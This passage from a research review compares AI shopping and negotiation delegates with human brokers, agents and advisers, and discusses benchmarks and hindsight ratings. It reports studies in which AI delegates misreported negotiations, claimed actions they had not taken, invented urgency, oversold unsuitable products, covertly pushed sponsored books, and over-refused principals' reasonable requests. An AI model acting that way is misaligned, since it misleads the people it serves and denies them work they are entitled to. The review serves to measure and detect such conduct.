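Having a user present raised payouts by 13.7% on average. The gain disappeared when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only at the start. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.6 Terra's own bargaining ability, so delegates with human users might gain less.

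But some delegates also misled their users. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and looked for three kinds of misconduct.

| Conduct towards the user | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Misreporting the negotiation or leaving out an important alternative | 13.0% |
| Claiming to have done something it had not done | 3.3% |
| Applying pressure with unsupported claims of urgency | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 14.3% |

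In one game, the delegate urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. In another, the delegate told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge belongs to the same family as the two models with the lowest rates, so the differences between models call for some caution. Misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5% when the delegate had a user. This is better evidence that a user's presence changes conduct than the 14.3% rate of misreporting, which can't be compared with the other condition because the delegate there had no user to mislead.

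Misreporting makes a benchmark unreliable if the principal gets it from the delegate. Suppose the delegate that paid $90 falsely tells the buyer that the seller would not have gone below $85. The buyer would calculate that the delegate captured (100 − 90)/(100 − 85), or two thirds, of the bargaining range, when the true figure is a quarter. Requiring the principal's approval doesn't solve this. The simulated users in PRESENT had to approve every deal, but they relied on the delegate's account to do so. The researcher should take the benchmark from the negotiation log or an independent source.

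Scores based only on results would not reveal such conduct either. In PRESENT, misreporting had almost no correlation with payout (0.03), so choosing the delegates with the highest payouts would not have removed the dishonest ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of misreporting and the largest gain from having a user present, at 19.0%. Due Diligence would probably not help much, because it measures how the delegate bargains, not what it tells its principal afterwards.

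Researchers therefore need to score conduct separately. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, the source of three of PRESENT's games, scores it with a test called PrincipalBench. A program searches the delegate's messages for facts the principal wanted to keep private, and two AI judges look for other kinds of harm. In a car sale, for example, a delegate can fail by revealing the seller's minimum price, by giving in to an ultimatum, or by hinting that the seller "seems pretty motivated". Three of the 13 models tested refused their own principal's reasonable requests so often that they failed more than half of the cases. Checking the delegate's reports against the log, as Pan and colleagues did, would complement these measures.

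### From simulated deals to real satisfaction

None of these studies measured how satisfied human principals were with an AI delegate's deals. Qian and colleagues' participants rated their experience of playing for themselves, Oh and colleagues' participants judged other parties' negotiations, and PRESENT's users were simulated. The studies can therefore show that a deal was poor or a delegate dishonest, but not whether the principal would have noticed.

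The scores are also hard to calculate for real deals, where the seller's limit is unknown. If a researcher estimates the desk seller's limit at $80 instead of $60, the score for the $90 deal rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which moves it from poor to good in Microsoft's categories. The principal's own limit may be uncertain too. Microsoft also acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a valuable relationship, but its scores do not account for this.

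A delegate's score also depends on its opponent. GPT-5.4 captured more than half of the bargaining range in *TERMS-Bench* but almost none of it when buying from Gemini 3 Flash in Microsoft's test. The opponent may not explain the whole difference, because the tests also differ in other ways, such as who makes the first offer. Still, a single counterpart poorly represents the sellers a delegate might meet. Rankings may carry over better than scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with ones based on Amazon's price history, the ranking of eleven models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90), although the counterpart still followed the same rules.

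Researchers could easily add human principals to these simulations. Participants would say what they wanted and how much they would pay, and an AI delegate would bargain for them with one of several simulated sellers. Researchers would pay participants their surplus in cash so that the result mattered to them. Half would receive the delegate's report and half a neutral summary of the log, and all would then rate the delegate. Comparing the ratings with Outcome Optimality would show how well satisfaction tracks the quality of the deal, and comparing the two groups would show how much the delegate's report affects the ratings.

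## Market prices and matched transactions as the benchmark

In real deals, where the seller's limit is unknown, researchers can compare a price with what other people paid. The comparison is fair only if those people bought the same thing under the same conditions. Economists who study stockbrokers, estate agents and financial advisers have found ways to get close to such a match, and most of their designs would work for AI delegates too.

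### Identical orders at the same moment

Shares of the same company are interchangeable, which makes stockbrokers unusually easy to compare. In 2021, five finance professors placed identical orders in two brokerage accounts to test an algorithm. The next day, one account was down $150 and the other was up $12, according to InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* (2022).

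Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) then investigated this deliberately in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, using six accounts at five American brokers to place 85,000 simultaneous orders with their own money. The main sample covered 128 stocks over five and a half months, and most orders were for about $100. The professors bought the same stock through several accounts at once, sold it about half an hour later, and randomized which account went first.

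To work out what each broker cost them, they had to remove the movement of the stock itself. Exchanges continuously display the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller is asking, and the midpoint between the two is a reasonable estimate of what the share is worth at that moment. The cost of buying and reselling is then

cost = percentage change in the midpoint − percentage gain on the trade

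Suppose the midpoint of a share's price rises from $100 to $101 while an investor buys at $100.20 and sells at $100.80. The investor gains 0.6% on a share that rose by 1%, so trading cost 0.4%. An investor who sees only the 60-cent profit has no reason to suspect that cost.

| Account | Cost of buying and reselling | Payment to the broker for each share |
|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.072% | 0.099 cents |
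| E*Trade | 0.197% | 0.180 cents |
| Fidelity | 0.234% | none |
| Robinhood | 0.314% | 0.215 cents |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 0.444% | not available |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0.462% | none |

Someone who bought and resold $1,000 of stock a hundred times a year would pay $72 at the cheapest broker and $462 at the most expensive. These figures exclude commissions, which only Interactive Brokers Pro charged. Olin Business School's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022) estimates that each hundredth of a percentage point costs retail traders $2.8 billion a year. That estimate assumes an average trade of $8,000, but the trades in the experiment did not exceed $5,000.

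This is nearly a pure counterfactual. The good, the moment and the customer are the same, and the orders are too small to use up the supply or move the price, so one broker's purchase doesn't affect the next one's. Schwarz and colleagues found that orders placed second, third or later got practically the same prices as those placed first. In Project Deal, the purchases could not be kept independent in this way because the agents were competing for the same few goods.

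A researcher could copy the design by asking several AI shopping agents, at the same minute and from the same address, to buy the same model of new phone. This would work for anything standardized and plentiful, but not for the used desk, since there is only one.

### What the gap between brokers means

Even a clean comparison doesn't show why one delegate got a worse price. Brokers send most small orders to *wholesalers*, trading firms that fill the orders themselves and often pay the broker for sending them. The differences in price between accounts don't seem to come from brokers accepting worse prices in return for these payments. The payments came to about a fifth of a cent per share at most, while the average difference between the best and worst accounts was about five cents. Fidelity and Interactive Brokers Pro received no payments and still got worse prices than TD Ameritrade.

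The choice of wholesaler didn't explain the gap either, because wholesalers were giving different brokers different prices for the same trade. When TD Ameritrade and Robinhood sent matching orders to the same wholesaler, the prices they got differed as much as when they used different wholesalers.

One possible reason is that some brokers' customers are less profitable to trade with, perhaps because they know more about where prices are heading. Schwarz and colleagues have only suggestive evidence for this. If it is right, the professors paid more at some brokers because of those brokers' other customers, and such a broker would be a bad choice for them even if it were loyal and competent. AI delegates could have the same problem if sellers learned to recognize a company's agents and quoted them the prices that company's users usually accept.

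For options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, a conflict of interest seems a much more plausible explanation than it was for stocks. Huang and Schwarz (2026), two of the professors, described a similar experiment with about 7,000 orders at six brokers in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The cost of buying and reselling varied between brokers by 89% of the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices. Brokers that received larger payments got worse prices (a correlation of −0.91, though from only six brokers).

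CCMR, in *Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets*, objected that the options study drew conclusions about the whole market from market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. Huang and Schwarz answer that orders meant to execute immediately make up 62% of the volume that these brokers' customers trade. They also note that Robinhood's figures for its whole customer base are better than theirs but would still leave it in last place.

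The type of order does matter, however. *Price improvement* measures how far a trade beats the worst price the broker may legally give, as a share of the gap between the quoted prices, so a trade at the midpoint scores 50%. On whole shares, Fidelity averaged 35.8% and Robinhood 26.8%, but on fractions of a share, Fidelity averaged 13.9% and Robinhood 43.6%. Similarly, a ranking of AI delegates based on buying phones might be wrong about which is best at booking hotels.

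Brokers are principals when they choose a wholesaler, and they don't seem to use benchmarks well. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, analyzed 150,000 trades and found that, within the same broker, some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others. Most brokers hardly changed where they sent their orders, although in a simulation, choosing wholesalers by past performance lowered trading costs by 34%. If brokers rarely switch despite having professional staff and a legal duty to seek good prices, ordinary users probably won't switch AI delegates just because the data exist.

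### Would customers' ratings reflect the gap?

The professors were the only customers in the stock experiment, so it measured costs but not customer satisfaction. Researchers could survey customers of the same brokers about how good they think their prices are, then check whether the average answers rank the brokers in the same order as the matched trades did. The question would have to be about prices specifically, because a customer may be happy to pay 0.3% for an app that is pleasant to use.

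There are reasons to expect a weak match. The professors, who study markets, discovered the differences by accident. Huang and Schwarz recall that when the professors first published the differences, one of the brokers and some employees of financial regulators attributed them to delays in processing the orders. Huang and Schwarz also believe that people tend to assume a broker's duty of "best execution" guarantees the best price. People who assume this may not think there is anything to compare.

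### Estate agents who sell their own homes

Most things, including houses, are harder to match than shares. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) addresses this by comparing the homes that estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. The agents' skill should be about the same in both cases, but their incentives are very different. If an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, an offer $10,000 higher on a client's house earns the agent only $150, which may not seem worth another week of viewings. If the agent owns the house, the same increase is worth nearly the full $10,000.

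After controlling for observable features, Levitt and Syverson found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The obvious interpretation is that agents know how to get a better price by waiting, but advise their clients to sell too early.

But some clients may want to sell early. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, or nearly $1,200 for each extra day on the market. Few people are in that much of a hurry, but someone who has already bought another house might be, and an agent who sells quickly serves that client faithfully. The average over all sellers doesn't show which clients wanted a quick sale. An AI study can avoid the problem by asking principals about deadlines and other needs before the delegate starts.

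The more serious objection is that agents may own better houses. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, first reproduced the earlier result, finding that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta sold their own homes for 3% to 4% more. When they added information from written descriptions of the properties, the premium dissipated. A description might mention a renovated kitchen, while a standard database records only the number of rooms. They reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020. If they are right, much of the premium that looked like disloyalty came from differences between the houses.

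This correction could also go too far. If agents write more attractive descriptions of their own homes, controlling for the text removes part of the extra effort that the comparison is meant to detect. A researcher can't tell from the price data how much of the wording reflects the house and how much reflects the agent. Rerunning the same sale with an AI delegate avoids this problem.

### Advisers who take their own advice

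Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) made the same kind of comparison in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* and got the opposite result. They obtained records from two Canadian firms whose advisers recommend mutual funds and often earn commissions on them. The paper's 2018 version covers 3,276 advisers who had their own portfolios, and 488,263 clients, from 1999 to 2013.

| | Clients | Advisers |
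|---|---|---|
| Average annual fees of funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in low-cost passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Last year's performance of funds bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Annual return relative to benchmark, after fund fees | −3.07% | −3.66% |

The benchmark in the last row is the market return for taking similar risks. Advisers got some of their fees back as commissions on their own purchases. After these commissions and the remaining charges, clients' returns were 0.21 percentage points a year lower than advisers', a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

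The advisers gave their clients poor advice and followed it themselves. They probably did not buy expensive funds only to make a sales pitch more convincing, because clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to show it. Advisers also kept buying such funds after they had left the industry and had nobody to persuade.

Clients might also have picked advisers who shared their tastes. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or left the business. Differences between the clients explained 30.7% of the variation in the fees of the funds they bought. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 47.9%, so the advice did affect what people bought. Clients with moderate or high financial knowledge paid higher fees than those with little.

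The conclusion that these advisers were sincere but wrong depends on two comparisons. Clients' returns fell short of the market by about 3% a year, which the researchers might have blamed on commissions if they had made no other comparison. They also found almost no difference between the clients' returns and the advisers' own, which by itself might have suggested that the advice was good. Together, the two results suggest that the advisers were acting on mistaken beliefs. The estate agents seemed to know how to do better and to do it only for themselves, which suggests disloyalty, unless Liu and colleagues are right about the houses.

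The remedy depends on whether the problem is a conflict of interest or a mistaken belief. Banning commissions wouldn't change the advice of an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds. Similarly, if an AI delegate overpays because it wrongly believes that sellers never come down by more than 10%, removing its reasons to favour the seller won't help, but correcting the belief will.

Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge that some advisers in their sample may have been self-serving, and that other firms and countries may differ. They also point out that a firm with bad incentives could hire advisers who sincerely believe in its expensive products. This is unlikely at the two firms they studied, where advisers were more like franchisees than employees. But an AI company could do something similar by releasing whichever model overrates its partners' products. Comparing what the model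 buys for itself with what it buys for users would not reveal this.

Linnainmaa and colleagues think that advisers may build trust by holding portfolios similar to their clients'. If so, clients could become more satisfied when an adviser truthfully tells them "I own this fund myself," even though this is strong evidence of the adviser's sincerity and no evidence that the fund is good.

Experts' own purchases can still be a useful benchmark when the experts know what they are doing. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Bronnenberg and others in which pharmacists and chefs were more likely to buy cheaper store brands than nationally advertised ones. A researcher could compare what an AI delegate buys for its users with what such experts buy for themselves.

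### What happens when people see the market

The benchmarks described so far were for researchers. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) sent one to the people making the choice. Older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, choose between many private prescription drug plans, and the cheapest plan depends on which drugs a person takes. In a randomized experiment, some people received a letter with personalized information about what plans would cost them, which they could already have looked up for free. The sample was 451 people aged 65 and over, according to J-PAL's *Cutting Through the Clutter*.

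Among people who received the letter, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. Kling and colleagues report that recipients' predicted costs fell by an average of about $100 a year, or 5%. If the whole reduction came from the additional 11% who switched, they saved an average of about $900 a year. The figure is lower if the letter also helped people who would have switched anyway to choose a better plan.

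These people had been paying more than they needed to, and many would probably have said they were content with their plan, but the experiment measured switching and costs, not satisfaction. Some of the 72% who kept their plan may already have had a good one, and others may have valued a familiar insurer more than the savings.

The letter was useful because it was personalized. The average price of a plan would be little help to someone who takes one expensive drug that the plan doesn't cover. An AI delegate's principal also needs a personalized benchmark. If a buyer needs a desk that fits a narrow alcove, comparing its price with the average for used desks will make a good purchase look like a poor one.

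In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a new website that listed the pay of everyone at the university. They then surveyed employees about their jobs, including how satisfied they were. The message doubled the share of employees who used the website, and the vast majority of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

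Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to look for new work, while those who earned more than the median became no more satisfied. Nobody's salary had changed, so the information lowered satisfaction overall.

This differs from the coin experiment, in which hearing that a friend had paid more made buyers happier. The two settings have little in common, since the buyers imagined a single purchase while the employees learned about real colleagues they would keep seeing. Some well-paid employees may also have already assumed that they earned more than most, in which case they learned nothing new from the website.

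If principals of AI delegates react as the employees did, showing them what others paid will help identify bad delegates but not excellent ones. Ratings of worse-than-average deals will fall, while ratings of the rest will not change. The average rating will therefore fall, so a company that judges its product by average satisfaction has a reason not to show users market data.

Card and colleagues also found that an employee's rank mattered more than the size of the pay difference. A similar focus on rank could mislead principals when prices are close together. If ten buyers paid between $74 and $76 for similar desks, the one who paid $76 ranks last but overpaid by at most $2. A message such as "you paid $1 more than the typical buyer" would be more informative than "nine in ten buyers paid less than you".

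### Benchmarks that the seller of the service picks

Mutual funds show what happens when the party being judged chooses the benchmark. A fund names an index in its prospectus, and investors can compare its returns with that index. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that didn't match how they invested. For example, a fund that buys small companies might name an index of large ones, which would make its manager look very skilled in years when small companies outperform large ones.

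Funds that beat the index they had named as their benchmark attracted more money from investors, even after Sensoy controlled for performance measures that fit the funds' style better. This extra investment was unlikely to be a rational response to good management.

Funds can also change their benchmark later. *Mutual Fund Managers* (2017) describes the choice of index as strategic. Norway did not formally require funds to report a benchmark, and the industry association's recommendations were non-binding, so managers there would be expected to feel less pressure to keep the same one. A mismatch isn't always an attempt to deceive, however. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, summarizes later research that followed funds' declared benchmarks over time and found that mismatches were common at the start of the period, but also that funds choose benchmarks partly to distinguish their products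 from competitors'.

The developer of an AI delegate has even more freedom than a fund manager to choose a benchmark, because there is no standard index for used desks. If the seller asked $120 and the delegate paid $90, the developer can truthfully tell the buyer that the delegate saved them $30, even if another delegate would have paid $15 less. Some stockbrokers already report how far a trade beat the worst price they could legally have given. Huang and Schwarz compare this to a receipt that shows the discount from the list price but not the amount paid.

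### What a neutral price record would contain

A record of AI-made deals would let researchers and users make these comparisons without relying on the developer. The studies of human intermediaries suggest what the record should include.

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact item, its condition, and the delivery and return terms | A difference in quality can look like a difference in price, as it may have with agents' own homes. |
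| The time of the deal and the other offers open then | These stand in for the midpoint that Schwarz and colleagues used to remove market movements. |
| The total cost in dollars, including fees | A broker that charges no commission can still be expensive. |
| Payments from sellers or platforms to the delegate's developer | In options trading, larger payments went with worse prices. |
| The principal's price limit, deadline and other needs | A quick sale at a lower price may be what the principal wanted. |
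| Negotiations that ended without a deal | A delegate can look good on completed deals while missing many others. |
| The model and version of the delegate | A developer may change the model without changing the product's name. |

The entries should come from receipts and logs, since delegates sometimes misreport their own negotiations. Someone other than the developer should choose the benchmark before seeing the results. Price limits and deadlines would have to stay confidential, because a seller who could read them could use them to bargain for a higher price.

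A public record can miss important differences for years, as it did in US stock trading. Trading venues have had to publish statistics on the prices they give since the early 2000s. But the statistics combined the orders of all brokers, so nobody could see that a wholesaler treated some brokers better than others. They also left out orders for fewer than 100 shares, which many small investors place. The professors had to place 85,000 orders to find out what the statistics didn't show. A broader rule extends the reporting to large brokers, and in April 2026 Huang and Schwarz expected it to take effect that August.

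For options, where no such record exists, Huang and Schwarz propose that brokers show customers the estimated total cost in dollars before each trade and the actual cost afterwards. In their example, a broker with no fees gets customers a price only slightly better than the worst one allowed, which costs them $2 per contract. Another broker charges a $1 fee but trades at the midpoint, so the total is $1, half the cost of using the no-fee broker.

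A shopping platform could do the same by showing the buyer, before the AI delegate starts, what comparable desks have recently sold for. The buyer's expectation would then no longer depend on the delegate's own forecast.

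## Asking again after disclosure: hindsight ratings and regret

A researcher can also ask principals to rate a deal, tell them facts that the delegate or the seller had hidden, and ask them to rate it again. If the rating falls, part of the first rating depended on not knowing those facts. In some studies, principals can then reverse the deal, since people may say they regret a purchase without caring enough to return it. *Post-disclosure regret* is a principal's wish to reverse a choice after learning hidden facts, whether they only say so or act on it.

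The reversal researchers offer has to fit the question they are asking. The desk buyer paid $90 for a desk worth $100 to them. Learning that the seller would have taken $60 is annoying, but returning the desk for a refund would give up a $10 gain, so a sensible buyer keeps it. Keeping the desk shows only that the deal was better than no deal. To find out whether the buyer still wants the delegate, a researcher could ask who should handle the next purchase.

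### Two chatbots with the same rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used the two-stage design to compare two shopping chatbots. The chatbots only gave advice, and the shoppers decided what to buy.

Both chatbots started as Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot this way, except that a larger AI model played the shopper. They trained the other on feedback that the simulated shopper gave only after learning how the purchase had turned out, a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS).

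They then tested the chatbots on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios, with 10 people per chatbot in each scenario. Each participant had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

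| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before disclosure | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after disclosure | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (items returned) | 64% | 23% |

*True utility* is a score for the purchase that does not depend on anyone's opinion. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the item fails the requirement. If the item meets the requirement, the score is

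lowest price of any item that meets the requirement / price paid

Suppose a shop has two televisions that play 3D films, at $1,475 and $1,807, and a cheaper one that doesn't. A shopper who needs 3D scores 1 for the $1,475 set, 0.82 for the $1,807 set and −1 for the cheapest one.

A company that surveyed customers right after their purchase would have found no real difference between the chatbots, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot also did consistently better across the ten scenarios, so the result does not come from one or two odd products.

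Even before disclosure, people who had made better purchases gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher ratings (p = 0.0005). For the other chatbot, ratings had no detectable relationship with utility (p = 0.47), although utility varied more from shopper to shopper. With 100 people per chatbot, these p-values imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, though the sign of the second is unknown. A rating of about 3.7 therefore meant something different depending on how the developer had trained the chatbot.

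One of Liang and colleagues' examples suggests why. A simulated shopper wanted a television that could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three sets could and pointed to the cheapest, at $953, though its listing didn't specify 3D support. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $1,475 set, which had the feature. If a chatbot tells every shopper that the product is right for them, those who chose badly will leave as pleased as those who chose well, whereas shoppers with an honest chatbot will know when they can't find what they need.

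The evidence that the two correlations differ is weaker than the evidence that utility differs. If the smaller correlation is positive, comparing the two directly gives a p-value of about 0.05. The real uncertainty is greater, because shoppers in the same scenario heard the same prepared answers, so their ratings are not fully independent.

Training on immediate ratings can even produce a chatbot that users rate higher than one that serves them better. In a test with simulated shoppers and an older model, Llama-2-7B, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its utility was −0.71, meaning it left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

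The human study has two weaknesses as a test of regret. First, participants were shopping for imaginary products with an assigned requirement, and they earned $1.10 whatever they bought, so returning an item did not affect their pay. Second, the disclosure told them whether the item met the requirement, which was exactly what one of the chatbots had learned to get right.

### Why hindsight removes the incentive to oversell

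Liang and colleagues explain the result with two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, including their beliefs and what they intend to buy. Let s be the true state of the world, such as which televisions play 3D films. EU(s, z) is the utility the shopper can expect if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would. It adds up the benefits over time, with later ones counting for less.

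The *foresight value* is the average of EU(s, z) with s drawn from the shopper's own beliefs:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s ~ b(s | z)

The *hindsight value* averages the same quantity, but draws s from a *world model*, which is a separate prediction of how things will turn out:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s ~ P(s | w)

Here w is the information the world model has, which excludes the conversation. The conversation affects both values through what the shopper does, but it affects only the foresight value through what the shopper expects to happen.

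Suppose the $953 television is worth 1 to the shopper if it plays 3D films and −1 if it doesn't, and that one in five such sets does. The $1,475 set is worth 0.8 for certain. If the chatbot says the cheaper set plays 3D films, the shopper becomes 95% sure that it does and buys that set.

| Advice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "The $953 set plays 3D films" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
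| "Only the $1,475 set is certain to" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training on immediate ratings rewards the false claim, and training on hindsight ratings rewards the honest advice.

The world model doesn't need to be accurate for this to work, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own small one in the test with simulated shoppers, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than −0.71. But an inaccurate world model can still do harm. If it wrongly predicts that extended warranties pay off, training will favour chatbots that recommend them, even though no chatbot gains by exaggerating.

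The independence assumption is easy to break in practice, because a delegate that reports its own results can distort people's hindsight ratings as well as their first impressions.

The argument also requires the rater to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues assume a rater who is more likely to prefer the better of two outcomes the larger the difference between them. If the rater sees N steps into the future, the part they can't see changes the difference by at most

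γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. Asking for a rating when the desk arrives would miss a leg that breaks in the second year.

A more doubtful assumption is that people rate the outcome itself and not how it compares with what they expected. If they do compare the two, hindsight ratings remove the incentive to oversell but still reward a delegate for lowering expectations, as in the rating model. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 may therefore reflect some disappointment caused by the chatbot's promises, as well as the harm from a bad purchase.

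### What the disclosure left out

Liang and colleagues told buyers whether their item met the requirement, but nothing about the alternatives. In one of their examples, a simulated shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a hindsight-trained chatbot claimed that only the $950 one did. The shopper bought it and paid $180 more than necessary. Confirming that the racks are adjustable would not reveal the cheaper option, so the second rating would stay high. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such partial disclosure may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

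People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new from the disclosure, so someone who left because the chatbot wrongly said that no television met the requirement had no reason to lower their rating. The desk buyer's delegate could fail in the same way by walking away from a seller who would have agreed to $75, and this kind of disclosure would not reveal the mistake.

These gaps matter more if people naturally judge a choice against what they gave up. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do, and that human feedback reflects comparisons with the best possible outcome. If so, a buyer who sees only the chosen item has to guess at the alternatives, perhaps with the seller's or the delegate's help. Disclosing the cheapest item that met the requirement would give the buyer a real alternative to compare instead of a guess, but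 the buyer might then blame the delegate for missing options it could not have known about.

### Books that someone paid to promote

A hidden payment can influence a choice even when the product is good. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on this, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded titles. The average price was $7.40. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it retrieved as sponsored, without telling most participants.

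Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others used a chat assistant built on one of five leading models of early 2026. In one version, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In three other versions, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three included a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

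After choosing a book, participants filled in a survey and decided whether to keep the book or take $1. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Kept the book, before | Kept the book, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 4.00 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, neutral | 26.8% | 4.19 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
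| Chat, persuading | 61.2% | 4.16 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuading with labels | 55.5% | 4.11 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, persuading in secret | 40.7% | 4.11 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but only 22% of those in the ordinary persuasion condition reported any bias. The labels reduced the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

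Satisfaction was higher with chat than with search, though the difference was significant only for the neutral assistant and the one that persuaded without labels or instructions to hide the persuasion. The more important result here is that these two assistants' ratings differed by only 0.03 points, even though one had no instructions to favour anyone and the other was promoting sponsors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 points lower for the persuading assistant to 0.08 higher. This survey was large enough to rule out a substantial difference, unlike Project Deal's. Satisfaction scores were almost useless for detecting that the assistant was also serving sponsors.

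This may be partly because most of the satisfaction questions were about the tool, such as whether it was easy to use and whether people felt in control. But people were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit (3.84 with the neutral assistant and 3.79 with the persuading one).

### Why so few people gave up their book

After the debriefing, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition and by 1.2 points in the search condition. These figures understate the reaction, because most participants had already taken the $1 and had no book to give up. Among those who had first kept their book, 17% (26 of 152) gave it up in the ordinary persuasion condition and 8% (10 of 133) in the search condition.

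Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice, and conclude that persuasion created genuine conviction, which is possible. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as the others the assistant had found. Someone who asked for a novel about the Second World War and got one they hadn't heard of may have been happy with it, and so had little reason to want a different book after learning it was sponsored.

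Random sponsorship was a good way to measure how strongly an assistant can influence choices, but it limited how much participants had to regret. The result therefore doesn't show that people would stand by a worse product. Outside the study, a shop might promote whatever earns it the most, and a delegate might favour a seller who charges $15 more.

The $1 offer was also a blunt measure because it could detect a fall in someone's valuation only if it crossed $1. Nearly two thirds of people preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Someone whose valuation fell from $1.80 to $1.10 after the debriefing would still keep the book, and someone who had valued it at 50 cents had already taken the money. A list of offers, from 25 cents upwards, would measure how far each person's valuation fell. Carrying out each person's choice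 for one randomly drawn offer would give them a reason to answer honestly.

Another explanation is that people stick to a choice they have already made. They had decided to keep the book a few minutes earlier, and answering differently would mean admitting a mistake. Only 114 of the 2,012 participants changed their answer in either direction. To measure this effect, a researcher could ask a random half of participants to choose between the book and the money only after the debriefing. If far fewer of them kept the book than in the other half, many people in the other half probably kept it just to be consistent with their first answer.

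Some of those who did give up their book may have been angry about the manipulation rather than disappointed with the book, which is how Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall. Such anger is hard to separate from sensible caution, because learning that an assistant was paid to praise a book is a good reason to discount the praise. But two results suggest that the debriefing itself provoked some of the reaction. People who had seen the labels all along gave up their books about as often as those who hadn't. With the neutral assistant, which had not praised sponsored books any more than the others, 14 people switched from the book to the money and only one switched the other way.

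The search condition gives a rough idea of how many people change their minds for other reasons. The fall in the ordinary persuasion condition was about 4 points larger than in the search condition, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7. It was 2 points larger than in the neutral chat condition, and that interval includes zero. The experiment therefore can't show that being persuaded led to more regret than using a chat assistant that listed sponsored books first.

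Nobody observed what people would have chosen without the persuasion, which is the most important comparison for judging the assistant. A researcher could get closer to it by showing people the same five books again after the debriefing, all with neutral descriptions, and letting them swap. Some would swap for no particular reason, so people who had used the neutral assistant should get the same offer. If many more people swapped after using the persuading assistant, it had probably led them to books they liked less. Whether people take $1 for their book can't show this, because someone may prefer another book and still value their own at more than a dollar.

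### Regretting a result that went well

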